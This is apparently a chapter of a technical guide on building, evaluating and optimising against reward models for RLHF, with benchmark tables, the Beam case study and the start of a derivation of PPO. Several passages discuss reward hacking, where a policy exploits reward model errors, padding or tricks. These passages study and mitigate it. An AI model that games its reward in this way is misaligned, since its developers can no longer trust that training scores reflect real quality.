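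Reinforcement learning gives different results. *RewardBench 2* trained the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint with PPO against 17 of its reward models. The checkpoint started at an average of 54.1 over nine tasks, and most reasonably accurate reward models raised it to around 60, about the same as DPO. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led to much lower scores despite their higher accuracy, even though that model and Tulu share a pretrained base model. Scores were also lower when the reward model's training prompts differed from the PPO prompts.

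Other results show that a foreign reward model can work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a family of public reward models and use some of them to train two policies. These are the averages over four chat benchmarks:

| | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| RL with an older Skywork 8B reward model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| RL with the V2 4B reward model (Qwen3) | 38.2 | 50.2 |
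| RL with the V2 8B reward model (Llama 3.1) | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Official Instruct model | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The Llama-based reward model improved the Qwen policy by 12.3 points. This may be because the training prompts came from the same pool as the reward model's preference data, which avoided the prompt mismatch that hurt results in the Tulu experiments. The benchmarks also differ, since the Tulu tests covered mathematics and knowledge as well as chat.

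The policy's own SFT checkpoint is the safer default for initializing a reward model used in reinforcement learning, and it avoids converting text between two tokenizers. A stronger backbone is worth a second training run if the reward model will only rank finished samples, or if a short reinforcement learning run shows that it helps.

### How large it should be

A 7B policy usually gets a reward model of about its own size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, used a single 6B reward model for policies as large as 175B. Reward models of 175B could reach lower validation loss, but their training was less stable and they greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

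Much smaller reward models score lower. On Liu and colleagues' average of seven benchmarks, their Qwen3-based models score 70.9 at 0.6B, 75.2 at 1.7B, 77.8 at 4B and 79.3 at 8B. Their 8B model built on Llama 3.1 scores about 86, so changing the backbone made more difference than doubling the size. In the table above, the 4B reward model produced about two-thirds of the 8B model's gain on the Llama policy and five-sixths on the Qwen policy, although the two reward models differ in backbone as well as size.

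Memory is the main reason to consider a smaller reward model. At two bytes per weight, a 7B model takes about 14 GB, a 1.7B model takes 3.4 GB, and a 70B model takes 140 GB, which is more than one 80 GB GPU can hold. Scoring is fast because the reward model processes the whole response in one pass, whereas the policy generates it token by token. The reward model's size also affects how far the policy can be optimised against it before its scores become unreliable, and therefore how large the KL budget can be.

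### Epochs and learning rate

Lambert says reward models are most commonly trained for one epoch, a single pass over the data. In the InstructGPT paper, further passes made validation loss clearly worse. Later work sometimes uses more than one epoch. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in RLHF, training continued until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs, and accuracy hardly fell even after five. Eight of the 18 best reward models trained for *RewardBench 2* were trained for two epochs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also uses two epochs for HelpSteer3 and two similar datasets.

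These findings are compatible, because loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly, and the two scores in every pair differ by 1. Its loss is 0.56. If another epoch triples every score, accuracy stays at 75%, but the loss rises to 0.80 because the scores in the misranked pairs now differ by 3. Tripling the scores also makes the KL penalty a third as strong relative to the reward at the same β. A team that trains for two epochs should therefore watch held-out loss as well as accuracy.

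Published learning rates vary by more than a factor of ten. *GRAM* (2025) is a paper on generative reward models, but its row in the table covers the standard baselines.

| Work | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 6B | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 1 |
| *A Long Way to Go* | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 1–2 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, up to 10B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, searched per model | 64 | 1 |
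| Liu and colleagues, 8B development runs | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 | 1 |
| *GRAM* baselines | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 256 | 1 |

For their final runs, Liu and colleagues used batches of 10,240 pairs and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which saved about 35% of the training compute with no change in the results. That batch size is too large for a small project, because 20,000 pairs would make only two batches, compared with about 2,500 for their 26 million pairs. With a batch of 64, 20,000 pairs give 313 updates per epoch.

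A reasonable way to choose the learning rate is to train the reward model for two epochs at each of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵, saving a checkpoint every 20 updates, as Ahrabian and colleagues did, and then keep the checkpoint that does best on held-out prompts. At the 2 GPU-hours per 10,000 examples reported in *A Long Way to Go*, the three runs take about 24 GPU-hours in total for 20,000 pairs.

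### Margins and the scale of the scores

When annotators grade how much better one response is, the loss can include a margin based on that grade. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap before applying the logistic function, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences. For the correctly ranked pair above, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.26 to 0.60, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. It's probably best to leave it out at first.

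Another adjustment is to centre the scores on zero. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so training can leave their average anywhere, which can cause bugs. For example, if ordinary responses score about −3 and the training code gives a fixed reward of 0 to any response that hits the length limit, the policy learns never to finish, because running into the limit gets a higher reward.

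The simplest way to normalize the reward model's scores is to score the SFT checkpoint's responses to about 1,000 prompts, then subtract their mean from every later score and divide by their standard deviation. With a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a raw score of 6.0 becomes 1.2. The KL coefficient β must also be divided by 1.5 to keep the same balance between reward and KL penalty. Some training code instead adds a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the average score near zero.

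Neither method makes scores comparable across prompts. The reward model is trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its average score can differ from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to response quality. This matters less for RLOO and GRPO, which compare responses to the same prompt.

### Several attributes instead of one score

If annotators rate attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity separately, the head can return one number for each. Training minimises the squared error between predicted and actual ratings, and a weighted sum combines the predictions into a single reward. Ahrabian and colleagues searched over weights in steps of 0.05, allowing some to be negative, and chose those that best predicted held-out preferences.

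Consider two responses with these predicted ratings:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Reward without verbosity | Reward with verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | | |
| Long response | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.84 | 3.14 |
| Short response | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.78 | 3.48 |

The verbosity weight reverses the ranking, and the team can see why. The main advantages are this transparency and the ability to change the weights without retraining. But ratings of different attributes may overlap in what they measure. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, annotators rated nine attributes of conversational quality, and a single underlying factor correlated at 0.95 with overall preference.

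The Beam team also found that the right weights changed during training. How fully a response covered the request mattered most for early checkpoints, while focus mattered most for later ones, presumably because they already covered enough. A team that sets its weights using SFT responses should refit them when the policy has changed.

### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model, or judge, keeps the language model's normal output layer. It reads the prompt and the response, writes an assessment, and ends with a grade or a verdict. A pointwise judge grades one response at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two. A team can use an off-the-shelf model with a good prompt or train a judge on preference data.

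Writing out its reasoning helps a judge most when it has to work out whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues compared a panel of strong language models, including OpenAI's o3, with their best scalar reward model. The panel was 2.4 and 4.4 points more accurate on two benchmarks of objectively correct answers, while the scalar model was 4.1 points more accurate at predicting human votes. That comparison dates from 2025 and current judges are stronger, but Lambert still places generative reward models somewhat behind scalar ones on reward-model tests in the September 2026 edition of his book.

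Judges that write assessments also take more compute to run than scalar models. To score eight responses to one prompt, a scalar model makes eight quick passes, while a pairwise judge that compares every response with every other has to write 28 assessments. Comparing each response with one fixed anchor response reduces this to eight.

### How the Beam team used a pairwise judge

Reflection's report is unusually candid about using a generative reward model in training. Its model, Beam, is far larger than 7B, with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. For open-ended conversation, the team trained Beam using GRPO and a pairwise judge. Each prompt came with a fixed anchor response, which was written by another model and had to pass checks for factual accuracy and outdated information. The judge compared Beam's answer with the anchor on the nine attributes and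 chose one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The training code then mapped these levels onto a scale from 0 to 1.

The team tried two other ways of producing the reward. The first was pointwise scoring, but the scores for each prompt's responses fell within about a quarter of the available range, which made random grading errors more serious. If regrading the same response typically moves its score by 0.1, the noise is large compared with a spread of 0.25. The second was reading the preference from the judge's logits, the raw values behind its token probabilities. These saturated during training, so a response could earn nearly the maximum reward for a marginal improvement or none at all.

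Several details made the pairwise verdicts usable:

- The order of Beam's response and the anchor was fixed for each prompt. Any advantage from going first then applied to all of Beam's responses to that prompt, and GRPO's comparison within the group cancelled it.
- The anchors had to be hard to beat. Weak ones gave nearly maximal rewards from the start, and Beam outgrew those from mid-sized models by the end of training.
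- The training code subtracted a penalty proportional to answer length, because the judge preferred longer responses.
- Two extra graders reduced the reward for common tricks. One looked for unnecessary content such as needless follow-up questions, and the other for withheld content such as asking for clarification instead of answering. The team set the weight of each penalty according to how often the grader's flags matched human labels.

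The first version of the recipe peaked early, then collapsed as Beam learned to exploit the reward model. The second used a stronger judge and stronger anchors but stopped improving early. The third fixed the known exploits, and scores from a separate judge rose throughout training. That judge predicted that Beam would beat the open model GLM 5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. Because the team changed several things between versions, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

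Human labels kept both judges calibrated. Every two weeks, annotators compared responses from the latest checkpoints with those from other models on 200 to 300 prompts, with five people judging each pair. At the $5 per judgement estimated earlier, a round of 250 pairs would cost about $6,250. A smaller team could start with one round before training and one after the first promising run.

### Removing length and style bias

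Reward models often learn to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench tests for this by varying the style of correct and incorrect responses. Liu and colleagues report that a well-regarded 70B reward model picked the correct response 92.1% of the time when style favoured it, but 54.0% when style favoured the wrong response. An older 27B model from Skywork fell to 42.1%, worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues' new 8B model, trained with the same plain loss, fell only from 97.0% to 86.5%, which suggests that better data removes much of the problem.

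Balancing response lengths in the preference data, as described in the previous section, should therefore come first. If some bias remains, a team can correct it using held-out human labels. For each pair of responses, let $\Delta r$ be the difference in score and $\Delta \ell$ the difference in length, then fit

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta r + b\,\Delta \ell).$$

A negative $b$ means that the reward model gives more credit for length than people do. The corrected reward is $r + (b/a)\,\ell$. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is −0.18 per 100 tokens, the correction subtracts 0.2 per 100 tokens. A 600-token response with a score of 2.4 drops to 1.2, while a 300-token response with a score of 2.0 drops to 1.4 and now ranks first. This approach is safer than removing all correlation between score and length, because some questions need long answers. It fails if the annotators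 reward padding.

Formatting needs a similar check. A team can remove the headings, bold text and bullet points from 200 responses, keep the content the same, and compare the scores of the two versions. Adding some of these pairs to the training set as ties, with a target probability of 50%, should bring their scores closer together. The team has to test separately whether the correction extends to other stylistic habits.

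The Beam team also found a way to predict which habits a reward would encourage. Let $p$ be the share of responses with some habit, such as unnecessary formatting, and let $g$ be how much higher they score than other responses to the same prompt, in standard deviations. The log-odds $L$ of the habit then change during training at roughly

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where the constant $c$ comes from one completed run. A few dozen prompts with several scored responses each are enough to estimate $p$ and $g$ before training. With $g = 0.5$, a habit present in 20% of responses grows initially at a rate of $0.16c$, about 16 times as fast as one present in 1%. A common habit with a small advantage can therefore spread quickly, while a rare exploit may take much longer to appear. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that these estimates correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour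 would grow or shrink under different rewards.

### What an ensemble can and cannot fix

A team can train several reward models and combine their scores. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models. If each of $K$ models has error variance $v$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the average has variance

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

Averaging four reward models halves the typical error if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation between their errors is 0.7, the reduction is only 12%, and adding more models can't raise it above about 16%.

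Taking the lowest score is more cautious than averaging. If three models score a response 3, 3 and 0, the average is 2 but the minimum is 0, so the policy gains nothing by raising only two of the scores. However, a good response gets a low score if even one model underrates it. Neither rule helps if all three models score a padded answer 3. Models trained on the same pairs often share such errors, even with different random seeds, because the errors are in the labels.

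Liu and colleagues provide some evidence from data filtering. They used reward models to decide which existing preference labels to keep and which to reverse, then checked the decisions against human judgement. On kept labels, two older Skywork models agreed with people 69% and 72% of the time, and combining them gave 71%. A model trained on labels from language models reached 78%, one trained only on human-verified labels reached 84%, and the two together reached 86%. On reversed labels, the same two models reached 79% and 88% separately and 92% together. These results don't measure resistance to a policy under training, but they fit the expectation that ensemble members trained on different labels add more.

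Three 7B reward models need about 42 GB for their weights. That memory is easiest to justify if the models differ in backbone and training data. If only one dataset is available, improving its labels is likely to help more than training a second copy of the model.

### Using a public reward model

A team may be able to use an existing reward model instead of training one. The eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, for example, range from 0.6B to 8B parameters. To train them, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs guided by similar verified examples. The researchers then trained a reward model on the result, looked for pairs like those it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times, which produced about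 a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions without further human work.

Careful human checking improved the reward model more than a larger volume of data did. The initial model averaged 71.0. Adding data labelled by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators had guidelines for each pair, and to 3.2 when they followed the full procedure with search and other tools. In another experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the initial model.

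Skywork's result is hard for a small team to match on general chat. When Liu and colleagues trained reward models on individual public datasets, the best model averaged 69.4 over the seven benchmarks and the one trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2, compared with about 86 for Skywork's 8B model. Training the final models took 64 H800 GPUs, not counting annotation.

A public reward model suits a project that aims for broadly helpful English chat, or one that needs to rank samples before it has its own labels. It is a poor fit when "better" means something specific, such as matching a company's tone or meeting a clinical standard, because public annotators never judged that. A public model can also help one policy and hurt another. In the policy table earlier in this section, the older Skywork 8B reward model improved the Qwen policy by 5.9 points but made the Llama policy 1.6 points worse.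 *RewardBench 2* recommends using a top-scoring reward model's recipe to train one in one's own setup, instead of using the checkpoint, which is sensible for PPO when the data is available.

The 500-pair pilot described earlier can help the team decide which model to start from. If the public model agrees with the majority label on 78% of pairs and the team's own model on 72%, the public model is the better starting point. If the public model reaches only 65%, the team's preferences probably differ from those in the public data. The team can also continue training the public model on the team's own pairs. *GRAM* does this with a generative reward model, using two epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. With a few thousand pairs, a lower rate is a sensible first try, and the team should compare the adapted model with the original on held-out pairs.

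## Testing the reward model before training on it

Testing a reward model takes very little compute compared with training a policy against it. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, scoring an 8B reward model on the benchmark took about eight minutes, while each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. But the usual test, accuracy on held-out pairs, poorly predicts how training will turn out.

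### What held-out accuracy measures

Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Label noise limits how high it can go. If a reward model ranks a fraction $a$ of pairs correctly and each label is right with probability $p$, independently of the model's errors, the measured accuracy is

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p).$$

If labels are correct with probability $p = 0.84$, as estimated earlier from InstructGPT's agreement rate, a perfect reward model scores 84%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 77%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 70%. Label noise shrinks a ten-point difference in true accuracy to about seven points, and a test on 500 pairs has a standard error of about two points.

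Good reward models can therefore have similar accuracy scores. In *R-Align* (2026), generative reward models all scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, and their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained against them. A measure of whether the reward models' rationales were sound predicted policy quality better.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the test responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the policy and from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 59% of the policy's pairs. The one trained only on the policy's pairs ranked 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly.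 A team that tested only on UltraFeedback would have picked the first model. That would have been the wrong choice, because models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback and low accuracy on the policy's responses tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the score.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found less reason to test reward models on the policy's own responses. Switching to those responses raised the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the error, and lowered the correlation with best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64. But their reward models differed only in how many training labels the researchers had flipped, so none had seen more text like the policy's than the others had. Razin and colleagues' setup is closer to that of a team choosing between reward models with different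 training data.

### What RewardBench 2 can predict

The original *RewardBench* (2024) paired one chosen response with one rejected response on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Shortcuts in the data may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues point out that chosen answers to the benchmark's mathematics prompts appear in a LaTeX box while rejected ones follow the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can score well by recognising the format.

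*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones. The last column gives the results for Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, the highest-scoring model in the paper.

| Domain | Prompts | What the correct response does | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
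| Precise instruction-following | 160 | Obeys a checkable constraint | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several right answers | 81.2 |

The Ties domain includes prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, and Ties has fewer prompts than Focus, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as a Focus prompt.

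Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on its first version. Harder questions explain only part of the drop. A reward model that picks the better response in 90% of single comparisons would score the correct response above all three alternatives about 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent, so the change from one alternative to three could by itself produce most of the drop.

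The benchmark predicts best-of-N well. The team sampled 16 responses per prompt from the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint on seven evaluations and let each of 113 reward models pick one. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The 17 PPO runs described in the previous section, which started from an average of 54.1, gave a different picture:

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
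|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately bad labels (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, other training prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The two averages cover different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. A very low benchmark score predicts a bad PPO result, but above about 50 the score barely predicts the result at all. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

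The Llama-based reward models made the best picks in the best-of-16 test, but PPO with them did poorly even at a lower KL coefficient. They evidently ranked the checkpoint's responses well, so the cause is probably something the best-of-16 test doesn't measure. Their scores may have been too close together, or may have become unreliable once training changed the policy. The runs don't show which, and they include only reward models that share Tulu's tokenizer, so a Qwen-based one might behave differently.

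### Accurate rankings with nearly equal scores

Razin and colleagues give a mathematical reason why good rankings may not be enough. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores across responses the policy samples for one prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model with perfect accuracy can still score the responses almost equally and have almost no variance.

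Suppose a policy gives each of four responses a probability of 25%:

| Response | Gold reward | Flat reward model | Spread-out reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.05 | 0.0 |
| C | 2 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| D | 3 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.003 | 0.625 |
| Initial rate of gold reward increase | | 0.016 | 0.156 |

In the simplest form of policy gradient training, each response's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With the flat model, D's logit rises at 0.25 × 0.075 = 0.019. With the spread-out model, it rises at 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, even though that model wrongly puts D below C. The combined changes in all four logits initially raise gold reward ten times as fast with the less accurate model. With unlimited training and no KL penalty,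 the flat model would still produce a higher gold reward, because training on it leads to D, while training on the spread-out model leads to C.

Multiplying the flat model's scores by ten would fix this example. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model's scores vary widely across responses in general but hardly at all across this policy's responses. GRPO usually divides scores by their spread within each group of responses, which enlarges small gaps and scoring errors equally.

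The main theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. It applies to both gold and proxy reward. Two further theorems show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost entirely inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

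The bound is only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The analysis assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples. Razin and colleagues prove the two comparisons between reward models only for tabular policies, which store a separate adjustable number for every response. They prove only that such reward models exist, so a team can't infer how common the problem is.

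The experiments used a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, trained with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM, a strong reward model, supplying the gold reward. They compared five trained reward models (the proxies), whose variance ranged from 0.31 to 0.63, with a perfectly accurate model whose variance had been reduced to 0.11. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised gold reward much more slowly than training on the others. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. In longer runs, gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and could fall.

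The evidence from the five trained models is less conclusive than these correlations suggest. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together in those models, so the contrast between the two properties depends heavily on the artificially flattened model. A second experiment used four public reward models on Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies of up to 3B parameters. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The one with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and gold reward didn't increase correspondingly.

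### Does accuracy predict policy quality?

The differences between the studies' results can be explained by the reward models they used. Wen and colleagues found fairly strong correlations using ten Llama-3-8B reward models with different amounts of label noise. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies of 1B to 3B parameters with RLOO against 13 existing reward models and found correlations below 0.4, some of them negative. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best language models. Accuracy seems to identify reward models with badly corrupted labels but to be much worse at ranking decent ones. The PPO table above shows the same pattern.

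Shang and colleagues explain part of this by showing that some ranking errors are harmless. If a bad response outranks a good one but still scores below the policy's average, training usually makes it less likely. Underrating a common, mediocre response can even speed up learning, because with a fairly high score it can absorb most of the policy's probability before a rare, excellent response becomes likely. Their adjusted accuracy doesn't count an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

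Later work also suggests that spread matters. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8B judge was highly accurate on a fixed test set but gave nearly constant scores within each group of four responses during GRPO. A 1.7B judge with more varied scores trained the best policy. The researchers inspected only eight groups per judge, so this evidence is only suggestive.

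But more spread in reward scores is not always better. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) shows that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good responses, which can lead to bad policies. Grouping scores that the reward model can't reliably tell apart reduced reward hacking. The two findings are compatible if score gaps help when they separate good responses from bad ones but harm when they separate equally good ones.

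Which reward model is better can also depend on how long training lasts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared 4B judges trained on preferences with off-the-shelf ones. The policy trained with one of the preference-trained judges peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, its counterpart trained with the off-the-shelf judge was at 542. Testing the judges on the starting policy alone could not have shown this reversal.

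### A test procedure for a 7B project

1. **Sample from the SFT checkpoint.** Take 300 prompts from those the policy will train on, 60 in each of five categories, and sample 64 responses to each. At the response length and generation speed used earlier, this takes about 50 minutes on one eight-GPU node. Choose prompts on which the checkpoint sometimes fails. The *RewardBench 2* team avoided stronger models in its best-of-16 test because too many of their responses were already correct.

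2. **Measure accuracy by category.** Have people or a stronger model label two pairs per prompt, 600 in total. With 120 pairs per category, the standard error is about four points, so ignore small differences. If an AI judge makes labels cheap, rank five responses per prompt instead. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, this raised the rank correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. With a fixed annotation budget, ranking more responses had no clear advantage for PPO.

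3. **Measure the spread within each prompt.** Divide all scores by their standard deviation over the whole sample, then compute the average variance within a prompt. A value of 0.04 means that only 4% of the variation separates responses to the same prompt. Next, compare score gaps on pairs with a clear winner and pairs the judges consider tied. Average gaps of 0.9 and 0.3 are encouraging, while 0.7 and 0.6 suggest that most of the spread is noise.

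4. **Check length and wording.** Correlate score with length within each prompt, then count how often the longer response wins according to the reward model and according to the judges. Figures of 70% and 55% would indicate a bias. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, show what is at stake: RLOO with more robust 8B reward models shortened responses by 40% and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7%. Also paraphrase 100 responses without changing their meaning and see whether the rankings survive. In Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), *reWordBench*, policies aligned with reward models trained to withstand such changes won up to 59% of comparisons with a standard one.

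5. **Run a best-of-N trial.** For N = 4, 16 and 64, have judges compare the reward model's pick with a random other response to the same prompt, without knowing which is which. Suppose the picks win 58%, 63% and 57% of the time. The fall at 64 may be early overoptimisation, but with 300 comparisons at each N it is only about one and a half standard errors, so add prompts before acting on it. All 900 comparisons would cost about $4,500 with human judges at $5 each, or $5 with an AI judge at the prices assumed earlier. Best-of-64 corresponds to only about 3.2 nats of KL divergence, so a good result doesn't clear the reward model for a run that goes much further.

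Best-of-N depends only on rankings, so it can't detect a flat reward model, and the third test is needed for that. Best-of-N is still the most direct check on whether the rankings are useful for this policy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that retraining a reward model on verified outputs from the policy made it better at selecting image captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

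These cut-offs for returning to the data are rules of thumb:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Best-of-16 picks win less than 55% of comparisons | Stop. Check the labels, then collect pairs from the SFT checkpoint |
| Accuracy on policy pairs is 10 points below accuracy on the original held-out pairs | Add pairs from the SFT checkpoint |
| One category is close to 50% | Rewrite its guidelines and relabel, or leave it out of reinforcement learning |
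| Good accuracy, little spread within prompts | Add pairs from the SFT checkpoint, or try another backbone |
| Similar score gaps on ties and clear wins | Get cleaner labels on close pairs |
| Longer responses win far more often than judges think they should | Apply the length correction, then rebalance the pairs if the bias remains |

Adding on-policy pairs is a reasonable way to increase a low reward spread. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, reward variance doubled as the share of these pairs rose from 0% to 100%.

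Passing these tests shows only that the reward model works on the SFT checkpoint's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a toy problem in which the reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose, then declined until the reward model was retrained on newer samples. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), by contrast, a judge calibrated once on other models' answers gave probabilities close to the true accuracy of a 1.7B policy's answers throughout training. Repeating the accuracy and spread tests on 100 prompts with a later checkpoint will show whether the reward model still passes.

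## Optimising against the reward model: PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Once a reward model has passed its tests, the policy can train against it. PPO, RLOO and GRPO all repeat the same short loop, usually a few hundred times. They differ mainly in how they estimate a response's expected score.

### One training step

1. **Sample.** The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The code stores each token and the probability the policy gave it.
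2. **Score.** The reward model scores every response. Suppose one of them gets 1.2 after normalisation.
3. **Subtract the KL penalty.** This response's log-probability is 4 nats higher under the policy than under the reference model. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.2, which leaves a reward of 1.0. (GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss instead.)
4. **Compare with expectation.** If responses to this prompt earn 0.7 on average, this one did 0.3 better. That difference is its advantage.
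5. **Update.** The weights change so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so. The code then discards the responses and samples new ones.

### The policy gradient

The update needs the gradient of the expected reward. For one prompt, the expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $R$ is the reward after the penalty. Nobody can compute a sum over all responses, but since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$,

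$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it from a sample of them. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The code therefore only has to multiply that sum by the reward and flip the sign to get a loss, and automatic differentiation then computes the gradient.

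The raw estimate is very noisy. If all responses score between 9 and 11, every sampled response gets a strong upward push, and only the small differences between the pushes carry information. Subtracting a baseline of 10 leaves pushes between −1 and 1. The expected gradient stays the same for any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the response, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

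The KL penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero by the same identity.

PPO trains a separate network to supply the baseline. RLOO and GRPO use the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### PPO: a critic and a limit on each update

PPO dates from 2017 and was used to train OpenAI Five, which mastered the video game Dota 2. For language models, it needs four networks: the policy, the frozen reference model, the frozen reward model and a critic. At 7B parameters each, their weights alone take about 56 GB. Like the reward model, the critic outputs a single number, but it does so at every position, predicting the reward still to come from the prompt and the tokens so far.

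These predictions allow PPO to give each token its own advantage. Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction just before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reward at that token, which is the token's share of the KL penalty plus, at the last token only, the reward model's score. The surprise at token $t$ is $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, with $V$ set to zero after the end. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the surprises from that token onwards, giving later ones less weight:

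$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Take a four-token response with a final reward of 1.0, and ignore the KL penalty. With the common setting λ = 0.95:

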